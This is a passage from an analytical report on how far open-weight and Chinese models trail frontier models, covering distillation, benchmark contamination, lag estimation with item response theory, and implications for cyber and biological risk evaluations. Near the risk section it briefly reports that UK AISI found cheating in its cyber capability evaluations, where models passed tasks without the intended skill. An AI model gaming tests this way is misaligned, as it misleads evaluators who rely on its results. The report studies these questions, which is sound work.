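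If Lambert is right, distillation is also less likely to be the cause of a gap between public and private scores. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. It usually reduced the weaknesses that students picked up from SFT, but did not always remove them, as with AM-Thinking-32B.

### Test questions that pass through the teacher

A teacher that has memorised test questions might pass its knowledge of them to a student through its answers to other questions. Researchers call this data laundering. A developer could therefore remove every test question from the student's training data and still benefit from contamination.

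The original data-laundering experiments raised the worry that distilling from a contaminated teacher could make benchmark results meaningless. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination* (ICLR 2026) measured how large the effect usually is on eight classification benchmarks. Training directly on test data raised scores a lot. Training a clean student on a contaminated teacher's outputs raised them less on every benchmark, and the increase was statistically significant on only two.

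The benchmarks that gained most from direct contamination were not generally the ones that gained most through a contaminated teacher. Leakage mattered mainly when the ordinary training data differed greatly from the test data. The researchers tested this on two benchmarks where leakage had been negligible. When they made the training and test data less alike, leakage grew. One possible reason is that a student with suitable training data has little more to gain from a teacher trained on the test data.

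Students in these experiments chose among fixed labels. A language model that writes thousands of words of reasoning could reveal much more about a memorised problem, especially if the developer asks it to solve a similar one. The study therefore makes leakage a less likely general explanation but does not rule it out for reasoning traces.

Leakage also explains the results poorly. If Claude had memorised the answers to a public test and passed some of them on to a student, Claude's own score on that test would be inflated too, probably by more. Other things being equal, the student would then trail Claude by at least as much on the public test as on a private one. V4 and other open-weight models tend to trail by less on public tests. Leakage could still make a student look better than an undistilled model that had never seen the questions.

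### Near-duplicates of test questions

Filters that look for matching strings of words miss test questions that someone has reworded or independently reinvented. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for these in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few strong models whose makers publish that data. They converted the questions and training text into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then had another model judge whether the close matches were real. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later training.

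Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one near-duplicate, as did 76% of the problems the team took from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The team also found exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles in the reinforcement learning data, although Olmo's makers had reported results on that test.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. They paired MuSR, which requires reasoning about short stories, with a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective. They paired MBPP with HumanEval, which also tests writing short programs.

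| Benchmark and training | Half with duplicates in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, heavily altered versions | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| MBPP, no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, altered versions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

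On MuSR, training on only 125 problems raised the model's score by up to 22 points, even on the half it had not seen, but hardly changed its score on the detective puzzles. Altered MBPP problems were an exception, since training on them also raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. Training on altered ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no benefit, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse.

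A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The researchers replaced 5% of 10,000 ordinary training examples with near-duplicates of MuSR problems, using about as many per problem as they had found for MBPP in Olmo's real data. The model trained on the contaminated set scored 11.4 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than one trained on the clean set. The difference was 9.9 points for a Qwen3 model and 11.4 for a Qwen3.5 model.

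These gains are large enough to matter for the released models. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 0.65 in log-odds on the private PortBench but by only 0.28 on SWE-Bench Verified. The two deficits would be equal if V4's true SWE-Bench Verified score were about 66% instead of 74%, so 8 points of contamination would be enough to explain the difference. This assumes that Opus 4.6 gained nothing from contamination, but Spiesberger and colleagues expect near-duplicates in every large training set, including those of closed developers, and warn against treating Olmo as unusual just because its makers were open.

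Their fine-tuning experiments were also a form of distillation, because Olmo learned from reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. When a developer asks a strong teacher to solve problems like those in one benchmark, the coverage argument predicts that the student will really get better at that kind of problem but not at others. The MuSR result matches that prediction.

Private test questions would not expose this kind of gain, because a model trained on near-duplicates of the public questions in a benchmark such as *GIM* could score equally well on the private ones. Exposing it would require a different test of the same skill, as TrueDetective is for MuSR.

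### Targeting public benchmarks

A developer can also train for well-known tests on purpose, with or without a teacher model. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to check the result. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that critics of distillation overlook these environments. Leading American companies pay large sums for new ones, and their followers, often in China, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If a benchmark in a popular index can serve as an environment, or someone can build an imitation of it, Chinese developers can keep up on it without copying any model's answers.

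Lambert thinks Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones do, because they need to be seen as close behind the frontier. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from his newsletter Interconnects, ties this to fundraising and adoption. It also describes closed models as generally more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, which is an informal version of the matched-score claim. It treats distillation as helpful for benchmarks but "not a panacea". Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that distillation improves quality a bit, while extra tuning for benchmarks improves how people see the models.

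Lambert says that in his experience, open models handle long contexts less well and users have to restart their sessions more often. But he considers it "incredibly naive" to credit the models' success to benchmark tuning alone. Leech has also suggested that Chinese models may generalise less well to unseen tasks, without singling out copying as the reason.

Targeting would produce most of the effects that people blame on distillation. It would raise scores on the tests that customers know but not on private or obscure ones, which matches V4's results on PortBench and on CAISI's little-known hacking benchmark. It explains V4's result on FrontierScience less well. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on that public test, although DeepSeek had no obvious reason to favour it over the others.

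Copying and targeting are hard to separate because a developer can copy a model in order to target a test. A developer who wants a better score on coding tests may ask Claude for coding solutions, buy coding environments, or both. If the developer lost access to Claude and bought more environments instead, the public score might stay just as inflated. In that case the choice of what to train for would be the cause of the inflation, and distillation would be one means of achieving it.

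### Less computing power and narrower data

Chinese developers have less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A developer with so much less would probably trail the frontier whether or not it copied anyone. Lack of computing power explains a general shortfall better than it explains a difference between scores on public and private tests, but it can contribute to that difference too. A company with only enough computing power to train thoroughly in a few subjects is likely to choose the ones that well-known benchmarks measure.

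Data may be the more important shortage. Interconnected, a newsletter whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, reports that China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade training data. One research team had tried Chinese suppliers and found their data poor. The newsletter concludes that companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil mainly to make up for this shortage.

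If so, a lack of data causes both the copying and the weaknesses. The companies with the narrowest data would copy most and do worst on unfamiliar tasks, so copying and poor generalisation would be correlated even if copying did no harm. Copying might even have made these models broader than they would be without it.

Comparing Chinese developers could show whether distillation causes the gap only if some of them distilled much less than others. Interconnected argued that laboratories inside large companies, such as Alibaba's, have less need to distil because they can draw on data from the rest of the business. If distillation caused the weaknesses, Alibaba's models should then have held up better on private tests than those of the independent companies. But Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba involves more exchanges than its accusations against the other three companies combined.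 If the accusation is true, Alibaba cannot be used as the example of a developer that distilled little.

K3's uneven results fit several of these explanations. Anthropic accused Moonshot of seeking Claude's help with coding, tool use and vision, and K3 is strong at coding and office work but weak at advanced mathematics and cyberattacks. If the coverage argument is right, we would expect this pattern from the alleged prompts. However, a company that cared most about coding and tool use would also have devoted its own data and computing power to them. Moonshot's list of benchmarks, most of which tested vision or agentic work, suggests that it did.

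### Poor hosting

Hosting errors may have lowered some open-weight models' scores on private tests, but they do not easily explain V4's results, because CAISI ran the weights itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its set-up on GPQA Diamond.

That check would miss a fault that appears only in long sessions, after dozens of commands, because GPQA Diamond consists of short questions. But SWE-Bench Verified also requires long sessions, and CAISI used the same agent software there as on PortBench, so a general fault should have lowered V4's score on both. CAISI does say that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, software and token limits, but this applies to every model it tests.

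### The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini

If copying from American rivals inflated V4's public score, V4 should do worse on private tests than an American model with the same public score. CAISI's results include such a model, GPT-5.4 mini. The table repeats both models' scores on the software tests and adds how far each trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Deficit to GPT-5.5, public | Deficit to GPT-5.5, private |
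|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 0.40 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 0.46 | 1.63 |

Measured in log-odds, V4's deficit relative to GPT-5.5 is modest on the public test and almost four times as large on the private one. OpenAI's own small model shows the same pattern, slightly more strongly, so whatever makes models fall behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench is not peculiar to Chinese developers or to copying a rival without permission. Someone who compared only V4 and GPT-5.5 would miss this, and might conclude that V4 had copied GPT-5.5's performance on public tests without the ability behind it.

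The way CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini makes the comparison more convincing. CAISI wanted an American model for a cost comparison, and GPT-5.4 mini was the only one left after it excluded models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. It didn't use the private results to choose, so it did not select GPT-5.4 mini for sharing V4's weakness on PortBench.

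The two models are also close on CAISI's overall scale, with 800 points for V4 and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini. A difference of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so 51 points multiplies the odds by about 1.3. With margins of error of 28 and 46 points, V4's lead is slightly too small to be statistically significant.

PortBench is imprecise. The standard error of V4's score is 5.4 points, and if GPT-5.4 mini's is similar, V4's true score could be anywhere from 12 points below GPT-5.4 mini's to 18 points above it. A moderate hidden weakness in V4 would fit the data. PortBench is also the only private test on which the two models can be compared. V4 did especially badly against Opus 4.6 on CAISI's other private test, ARC-AGI-2, but GPT-5.4 mini has no score on that test because its run had technical problems.

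The greater problem is that GPT-5.4 mini may itself be distilled, since OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model, and testing the matched-score claim requires an undistilled one. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's mini models as distilled from larger ones and says they often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. CAISI's price limit also favoured small, cheap models, the kind developers most often make by distillation.

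If both models learned from teachers, their results may be similar because distillation inflated both public scores by about the same amount. Or distillation may have inflated neither score, and PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply than SWE-Bench Verified does. Opus 4.8's result favours the second explanation, because it beat GPT-5.5 on the public test but trailed it by a wide margin on PortBench. However, Anthropic has not disclosed all of Opus 4.8's training either.

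Large models that certainly had no teacher are becoming hard to find. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Western laboratories now use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic data. A better test would be to train one model twice, with and without a teacher's outputs, and compare the two versions on private tests once their public scores match. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate because its training data is public and, according to Lambert, its recipe includes reasoning traces from OpenThoughts, which researchers could remove.

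## What the evidence means for lag estimates

Evaluators often describe an open-weight or Chinese model as a certain number of months behind the frontier. Published estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro range from about two to eight months. The choice of tests explains part of that range, but evaluators also differ in how they convert scores into dates and how they define lag.

### How scores become months

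CAISI uses item response theory (IRT), a method first developed for human exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In the one-parameter version that CAISI chose, model i answers question j correctly with probability

p = σ(θ_i − δ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability, δ_j is the question's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. The difference θ_i − δ_j is the log-odds of success, so a model whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time.

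V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on CAISI's published scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 multiplies its odds by about 14, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

To estimate the lag, CAISI plots ability against release date and fits a straight line through the frontier models, those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance from a Chinese model back to the American line. If GPT-5, which V4 roughly matched, is also at about 800 points, the American frontier rose by roughly 55 points a month, or about 0.3 in log-odds, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. V4's 28-point margin of error would then shift the lag by only about half a month, while the choice of tests can shift it by far more.

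In an invented example, the best closed model has an ability of 3.0 today, and the closed frontier has been gaining 0.3 a month. Tests A and B are public, with difficulties of 1.0 and 1.5. Test C is private and as difficult as B. The tests have the same number of questions, and the questions within each test are equally hard. The closed model scores 88% on A and 82% on both B and C. A follower scores 85% on A, 77% on B and only 50% on C. The follower's fitted ability is the one at which its expected number of right answers equals its actual number.

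| Tests used | Follower's estimated ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both public) | 2.72 | 0.9 months |
| A and C (one private) | 1.99 | 3.4 months |
| C alone (private) | 1.50 | 5.0 months |

Swapping one public test for a private one of equal difficulty almost quadruples the lag. The middle estimate also fits neither result well. A model with an ability of 1.99 should score 73% on A and 62% on C, but the follower scored 85% and 50%. Neither a single ability figure nor the lag calculated from it shows this unevenness.

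Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) also estimates a slope for each benchmark, so benchmarks that sharply separate similar models have more influence on the result. The index uses models' overall benchmark scores and doesn't need every model to have been run on every benchmark. It can therefore compare models released years apart, but two models' index scores may be based on quite different benchmarks.

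### Which release to compare with

Frontier models are released at intervals, so a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier closed model. scaling01 describes three ways to date the lag, using the closed model that scores just above the follower, the one just below, or a smooth trend line. Using the model above gives a shorter lag than using the one below. A trend line avoids that choice but can hide a real change of pace.

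A small error in a model's estimated ability can also change which earlier release it is matched with, and therefore the lag. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, an ECI score of 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April, scored 144.9, which makes the lag about 7.5 months. If V3.2's true score were at the bottom of the interval, o3-mini would already have matched it in January, and the lag would be at least ten months. If it were at the top, the match could be Grok 4, released in July, and the lag would be under five months. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty would shift several models' scores together.

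The lag also depends on the date of measurement. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, although the model had not changed and the closed model it matched was still Claude Fable 5.1. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Averages taken only on release days leave out this increase.

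### Kimi K3 on two indexes

In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests. Until then, American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. scaling01 estimated shorter lags for K3, of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The ends of the first range are the ages of Fable 5, which scored higher than K3, and Opus 4.8, which scored lower. On the ECI, K3 scored between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

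The difference arises mainly because the indexes emphasize different abilities. Agentic work and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong at both. The preliminary ECI score used a different mix, including competition mathematics, factual recall, chess puzzles and FrontierMath, on which K3 did poorly. The indexes also weight benchmarks differently. Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, while the ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the results.

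scaling01 also predicted K3's ECI score from its Artificial Analysis score, using the usual relationship between the two indexes. The prediction was 158.3, but the score calculated from K3's actual results was 155.5. K3 therefore did somewhat worse on Epoch AI's tests than other models with the same Artificial Analysis score, which is the pattern that the matched-score claim predicts. The shortfall is weak evidence for that claim, however, because 155.5 is inside the prediction's 80% interval of 154.5 to 162.0. The comparison also can't separate inflated scores from real strength in coding.

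The choice of index has an even larger effect on forecasts. In scaling01's extension of the trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never catch up on the ECI. scaling01 sensibly prefers the ECI as a measure of general capability and treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness. A company choosing a coding agent may learn more from the shorter lag on the Artificial Analysis index, but K3's position on that index is a poor basis for judging its mathematics or its skill at cyberattacks.

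### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags so far are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag measures how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. If the follower is G points behind, the backward-looking lag is G divided by the frontier's past rate of progress, and the forward-looking lag is G divided by the follower's future rate. The two lags are equal only if the two rates are equal. For example, a follower 8 points behind a frontier that gained 2 points a month has a backward-looking lag of 4 months. If the follower gains 1.5 points a month, it will take 5.3 months to reach today's frontier, and the frontier will have advanced by then.

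For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, as the target. Its estimated ECI score of 161 was converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. The trend for Chinese models as a group was projected to reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement, with a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone were projected to reach it in late December 2026, 8.6 and 8.8 months after that announcement. Moonshot's projected date was only about five months after K3's announcement in mid-July.

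Such forecasts depend heavily on a few models. Anthropic's trend rose by 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and by 18.1 without it. UK AISI similarly warns that its estimate for cyber skills is backward-looking and does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Models that were four months behind the frontier in February could take much longer than that to match the models released in April.

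Later results suggest that Moonshot progressed faster than scaling01 expected, at least on one index. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. K3.1 Pro scored higher on it than Fable 5, whose ECI score of 160 is close to the estimate for Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about seven months after Mythos Preview was announced and less than five months after Fable 5 was released. But K3 had already done better on Artificial Analysis' tests than on Epoch AI's, so this does not show that K3.1 Pro would reach 161 on the ECI.

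A bolder forecast, in Dborin's *Prediction*, was wrong. Dborin extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index to zero and concluded that an open-weight model would match the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index at the time with 368 points, against 337 for K3.1 Pro.

### The main estimates side by side

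Most estimates from the past year use one of the methods above. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag from the first closed model with at least the same Intelligence Index score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of the ECI built for cyber skills. All the lags in the table are backward-looking.

| Source and date | Model | Tests | Lag in months |
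|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects, two not public | 8 |
| DeepSeek's own figures, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | ECI | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
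| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects | 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |

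The two short lag estimates for V4 agree closely, although one comes from DeepSeek's own results and the other from an outside index. DeepSeek could therefore appear two months behind without misreporting anything. CAISI's longer estimate comes from a different set of tests, including private ones, and from weighting each subject equally.

Lag estimates depend on the subject tested about as much as on the choice of index, and a model's lag in one subject can be shorter or longer than its overall lag. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall on CAISI's tests but only four months behind on cyber skills, where it matched Opus 4.6. K3 had a short lag on general indexes but scored far below the leading models on UK AISI's and CAISI's cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, almost twice its estimate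 of the general lag.

Some estimates appear to disagree because they cover different groups of models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Its estimates for open-weight models as a group are shorter, at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. That group also includes American models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka puts 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. Other estimates are looser. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on other organisations' data, and Interconnects says that open models have always been six to 18 months behind.

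Trends are hard to see across the table's rows because evaluators change their tests, as CAISI did between May and July. UK AISI's comparison across models is more consistent because it kept 70 of its narrow tasks the same. Its estimated lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Barry's October estimate of 6–7 months comes from a different set of tests, so it does not show that the cyber gap widened again.

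On current evidence, the best open-weight models are about three to five months behind on broad indexes and often six to eight months behind on private tests or tests in subjects their developers advertise less. The lower figures for K3 and V4 come from an index that suited both models.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much ability separates two models, because the same lag represents a larger difference when progress is faster. Epoch AI's average lag of four months in May corresponded to 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Mozilla fitted a lag of about 4.4 months to METR's time-horizon data, although METR has measured few recent Chinese models. Mozilla estimates that closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so that lag means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If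 horizons double every four months, which is scaling01's figure for software, the same lag means tasks 2.1 times as long.

### Correcting a lag for inflated scores

A lag estimate needs correcting only if the follower's scores are inflated more than the closed models' scores. If contaminated data raised every model's log-odds on a benchmark by the same amount, the IRT estimate of that benchmark's difficulty would fall and the ability estimates would not change.

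A backward-looking lag compares a new follower model with an older closed model, and the follower's developer has had more time to pick up leaked questions or buy training tasks that resemble the test. Lags measured on old public tests are therefore probably somewhat too short, even if all developers behave alike and none of them distils.

To correct for uneven inflation, an evaluator would estimate how much worse the follower does on an unseen test of the same skill than its public score predicts, in log-odds, and divide that by the frontier's monthly gain to get the months to add to the lag. V4's results on SWE-Bench Verified and the private PortBench show that this correction depends heavily on which model V4 is compared with. Relative to Opus 4.6, V4's deficit was 0.37 larger on PortBench, which adds about 1.2 months to a software engineering lag if the frontier gains 0.3 a month. Relative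 to GPT-5.5, the deficit was 1.11 larger, which adds 3.7 months. Relative to GPT-5.4 mini, the deficit was no larger, so the correction adds nothing.

These corrections also apply only to the inflated test. Software engineering had a fifth of the weight in CAISI's overall estimate, and SWE-Bench Verified had half of that, so even the largest correction would add only about 0.4 months to the overall lag.

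*How far behind are open models?* found lags roughly four months longer on private tests than on public ones. That difference is not a reliable standard correction, because the tests' difficulty and subject may account for some of it. Adding four months to CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 would also count the private tests twice, since CAISI had already included two.

Correcting lag estimates by a fixed number of months would be wrong even if the inflation were constant, because the same inflation changes the lag by more months when the frontier is moving more slowly. In the invented example, replacing test B with test C added 2.4 months to the lag. If the frontier had gained 0.15 a month instead of 0.3, the same scores would have added 4.9 months.

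Lag estimates are also subject to errors unrelated to inflation. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. This would make the lag look too long. Using release dates can make it look too short, because a closed laboratory may reach a level before it releases the model. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview, though possibly not the final one, on 24 February, six weeks before its announcement. scaling01 suggests that American laboratories' longer safety testing could add about another month to the real gap. Chinese developers may hold models back too, so this correction is as uncertain as the others.

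In practice, an uncorrected lag measured on tests close to the intended use is more useful than a general lag plus a guessed correction. If the only tests for that use are public, the measured lag is best treated as a minimum, without adding a specific number of months.

### If the teacher were withdrawn

A forward-looking lag estimate assumes that the follower will keep improving at roughly its past rate. If part of that improvement came from copying a rival's models, the rate could fall when the rival blocks access or stops releasing its best models. The follower's existing models would be unaffected, since their weights already contain whatever they learned. But its later models would have to reach each new level of capability without examples from a model that had already reached it.

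Suppose the frontier gains 2 points a month, and a follower 8 points behind has kept pace with the help of a teacher. Suppose also that without the teacher, the follower would gain only 1.2 points a month. A year after losing the teacher, it would be 17.6 points behind, and its backward-looking lag would have grown from 4 months to 8.8. At its slower rate, it would need almost 15 more months to reach the level the frontier had at the end of that year. How much the rate would actually fall depends on how much distillation contributes, which is disputed.

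Events in November 2026 gave the first rough test. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, but it was late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who partly attributed the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person said that new American limits on computing power could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure from both the American government and American laboratories.

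This is some evidence of dependence, but it comes from an anonymous source, and large models are often late for ordinary reasons. Limits on chips and on copying also tightened at about the same time, so even a clear slowdown in 2027 would not show which limit caused it. Moonshot's estimate covers only chips.

Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 while GLM-5.5 was delayed. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai can still make progress through its own engineering.

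Another reason to expect a smaller effect is Lambert's point that a developer might lose little by switching to an open-weight teacher. Followers also benefit from knowing what works. scaling01 lists this, along with distillation, training aimed at visible tests and luck, among the possible reasons why Chinese laboratories have made faster measured progress than American ones since about August to October 2025. Followers who lost access to a model's answers would still know that a certain ability is achievable, and would still have the published research on how to get it.

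The timing of K3.1 Pro also counts against the strongest form of dependence. Its weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's level on the Progress Index. To rely on Fable 5.1, Moonshot would have had to collect its answers, train on them and finish the model within about two months. More likely, any copying was from earlier models and Moonshot's own training supplied the rest. A developer that can surpass the models it copies from in this way would still make progress without them, but more slowly.

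A follower that lost access to its teacher model would find it harder to replace if it had less computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, more than its research lead of a few months. Without a teacher, a follower would need to find by experiment some of what it used to copy, and with less computing power it could run fewer experiments in parallel.

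American laboratories might also slow down deliberately, which would deprive followers of new teacher models without blocking anyone. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that policymakers should therefore ask what the gap would be in that case, instead of how many months it is now. The backward-looking lag would be misleading then, because it can grow while a follower catches up. Suppose the frontier stops after gaining 2 points a month, with a follower 8 points and therefore 4 months behind. If the follower gains 1 point a month for the next six months, it ends up only 2 points behind. But the frontier passed that level one month before it stopped, so the backward-looking lag has grown to 7 months.

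## What the evidence means for risk evaluations

Risk evaluations are meant to determine whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network or make a biological weapon, which a government cannot infer from a lag in months. With an imitator model, an evaluator can trust inflated headline scores and conclude that the model has dangerous abilities it lacks, or can test a capable model so poorly that it fails, for example because the prompt was unsuitable or the model ran out of tokens.

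Underestimating a model's capabilities is harder to undo when the weights are public. UK AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options by publishing the weights. Overestimating a model's capabilities could also do harm, by keeping a useful model from people who want to run it privately on their own hardware or from safety researchers who need access to the weights.

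Evaluators who suspect distillation have little reason to discount a model's score on a dangerous skill if it comes from a direct test with private tasks, because contamination should not have raised the score. Cheating still can. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass doesn't always show the intended skill. Reading the records of successful runs is a better remedy than a fixed discount, which would also mark down genuine successes.

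### Absolute thresholds

Risk depends mainly on whether a model has crossed the absolute threshold of skill needed for a particular kind of harm. That threshold depends on how well the targets defend themselves, and releasing a better model doesn't change it. Suppose closed models first became able to attack a certain kind of network eight months ago, and an open-weight model trails them by six months in that skill. The open-weight model is now as capable at this as closed models were six months ago, two months after they crossed the threshold, so it has crossed it too.

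Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills. Yet *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that it produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks used flaws whose fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack only once in ten attempts, but UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and included a deliberate way in, so the result does not extend to well-defended networks.

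Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that crossing such a threshold matters as much as people feared. Some had predicted disaster if criminals obtained a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Lambert argues that GLM-5.3 had reached that level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

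By 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this view but said he was nervous about it. A few weeks without visible disaster is limited evidence, because attacks can take time to prepare and victims may not report them. But his argument shows that a threshold for ability is not the same as a threshold for harm. An evaluator can measure a model's ability, but harm also depends on how quickly people install fixes and how many attackers use the model.

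The lag is still useful for planning. UK AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

### Skills that general scores miss

CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall but with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber skills. Inferring its cyber skills from its overall ability would have underestimated them by about two months. Z.ai published no cyber results of its own, so no headline score was available to correct that estimate.

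Other Chinese models have had the opposite profile. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that V3.1, then DeepSeek's best model, was furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more. K3 was also much closer to the frontier on general indexes than in cyberattacks. Using a standard adjustment to estimate cyber skill from general ability would therefore underestimate GLM-5.2 and overestimate K3.

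Distillation could make such profiles more common. According to the coverage argument, a student will be strongest where its developer concentrated the training prompts. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Chinese companies try to distil the best capabilities of each American model. A student that learned programming from one teacher and science from another might have an unusual mix of strengths. Nobody outside Z.ai knows whether GLM-5.2 acquired its cyber skills this way, and ordinary training in programming could also have produced them.

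A model's weakness in one dangerous subject doesn't show that it is weak in another. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent study, tested K3 on multiple-choice questions about biological knowledge that could be misused. K3 scored 88.9%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 86.7% and OpenAI's older GPT-4o at 85.0%. The questions are public, so contamination may have raised these scores, and knowing the answers is much easier than doing the laboratory work. Still, K3's cyber results alone would not have suggested that it would score above the other two.

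A developer can also deliberately reduce a model's dangerous abilities relative to its general ones, as Moonshot says it did with K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. If that worked, the model's three-month lag on Raschka's general measure would be a poor guide to its hacking skills.

### How weak tests hide ability

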